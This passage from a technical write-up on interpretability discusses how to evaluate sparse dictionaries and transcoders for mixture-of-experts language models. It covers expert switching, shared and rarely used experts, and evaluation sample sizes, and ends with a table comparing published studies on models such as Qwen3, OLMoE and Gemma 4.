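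| Activation at the dictionary's site | Experts in later layers | What the rise in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Chosen freely | All the damage |
| Reconstruction | Same as in the original run | Damage without switching |
| Original | Same as in the first row | Damage from switching alone |

The last two figures may not add up to the first, because the damage from a switch may depend on whether the activations have also changed. If most of the damage came from switching, one could train the dictionary with an extra penalty on changes in router scores. *EAQuant* (2025) uses a similar correction to preserve routing in quantized models.

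Switching is a particular concern for a full set of expert-aligned dictionaries. An error in one layer could change which experts the next layer selects, which would activate different banks there. The features would then describe a computation that the original model didn't perform on that token.

### The shared expert and rarely used experts

A test of the model's predictions favors an expert-aligned dictionary that leaves the shared expert's output intact over a whole-layer dictionary that replaces it. For example, suppose the shared expert and the routed experts each contribute half of the variance in a layer's output, and their outputs are uncorrelated. If a dictionary explains 60 percent of the routed half and the real shared expert supplies its own half, only 20 percent of the total variance is unexplained, so the score for the whole output is 80 percent.

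The simplest solution is to leave the shared expert running and have every dictionary approximate only the routed experts' combined output. *RouteVerify* does this when it replaces that output. A second test could also replace the shared expert and count the features used to replace it toward the budget. This second test is essential in models like Gemma 4, where the shared expert may have more influence than the routed ones.

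Rarely used experts need separate scores because they barely affect an average over all tokens. If substitution causes a KL divergence of 1 on the 0.5 percent of tokens routed to one expert, those tokens add only 0.005 to the average.

For a dictionary at any site, one can calculate the rise in loss over only the tokens that use a given expert, then average the scores for all experts with equal weights. These should be the tokens that use the expert in the original run, so that every dictionary has the same test set. In a model like Qwen3, seven other experts also run on each token, so the score doesn't isolate one expert's contribution, but it would show whether a dictionary fails where rare experts are active.

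These scores require a lot of text. Bistras and Johnson evaluated their dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, or an average of 15,625 outputs per expert. An expert that runs a tenth as often as average would have about 1,560 outputs, possibly from only a few documents.

### What the main studies measured

The table covers the main studies of MoE models at each site. Layer numbers follow each study's own convention.

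| Study | Site | Model and layers | Target | Main measures | Not tested or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Residual stream | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all layers | The stream | Steering and effects on training | Explained variance |
| Lasy and colleagues | Residual stream | OLMoE, four layers; gpt-oss-20b, five layers | The stream | Explained variance, prediction of routing, descriptions of experts | Whether experts group inputs that need similar processing |
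| Chaudhari and colleagues | Residual stream | Small MoE and dense models, layer 3 | Both models' activations | Explained variance, number of shared features | What the features respond to |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Summed output | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 4, 30 and 46 | Summed output | Explained variance, experts' shares, automatic interpretation | Effect of removing experts |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Whole-layer transcoder | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, layer 26 | Layer output | Match with neurons | Predictions after substitution |
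| Bistras and Johnson | Each routed expert | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, layer 15 | Separate expert outputs | Component explained variance, training time | Accuracy of the sum, predictions after substitution, readability |
| Herbst and colleagues | Neurons and whole experts | Six MoE models for probing, three for labels | None | Sparse probing, automatic interpretation | Effect of removing experts |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, first six layers for word pairs and all 30 for circuits | None | Word-pair detection, influence on predictions | Pruned neurons as a replacement for the layer |
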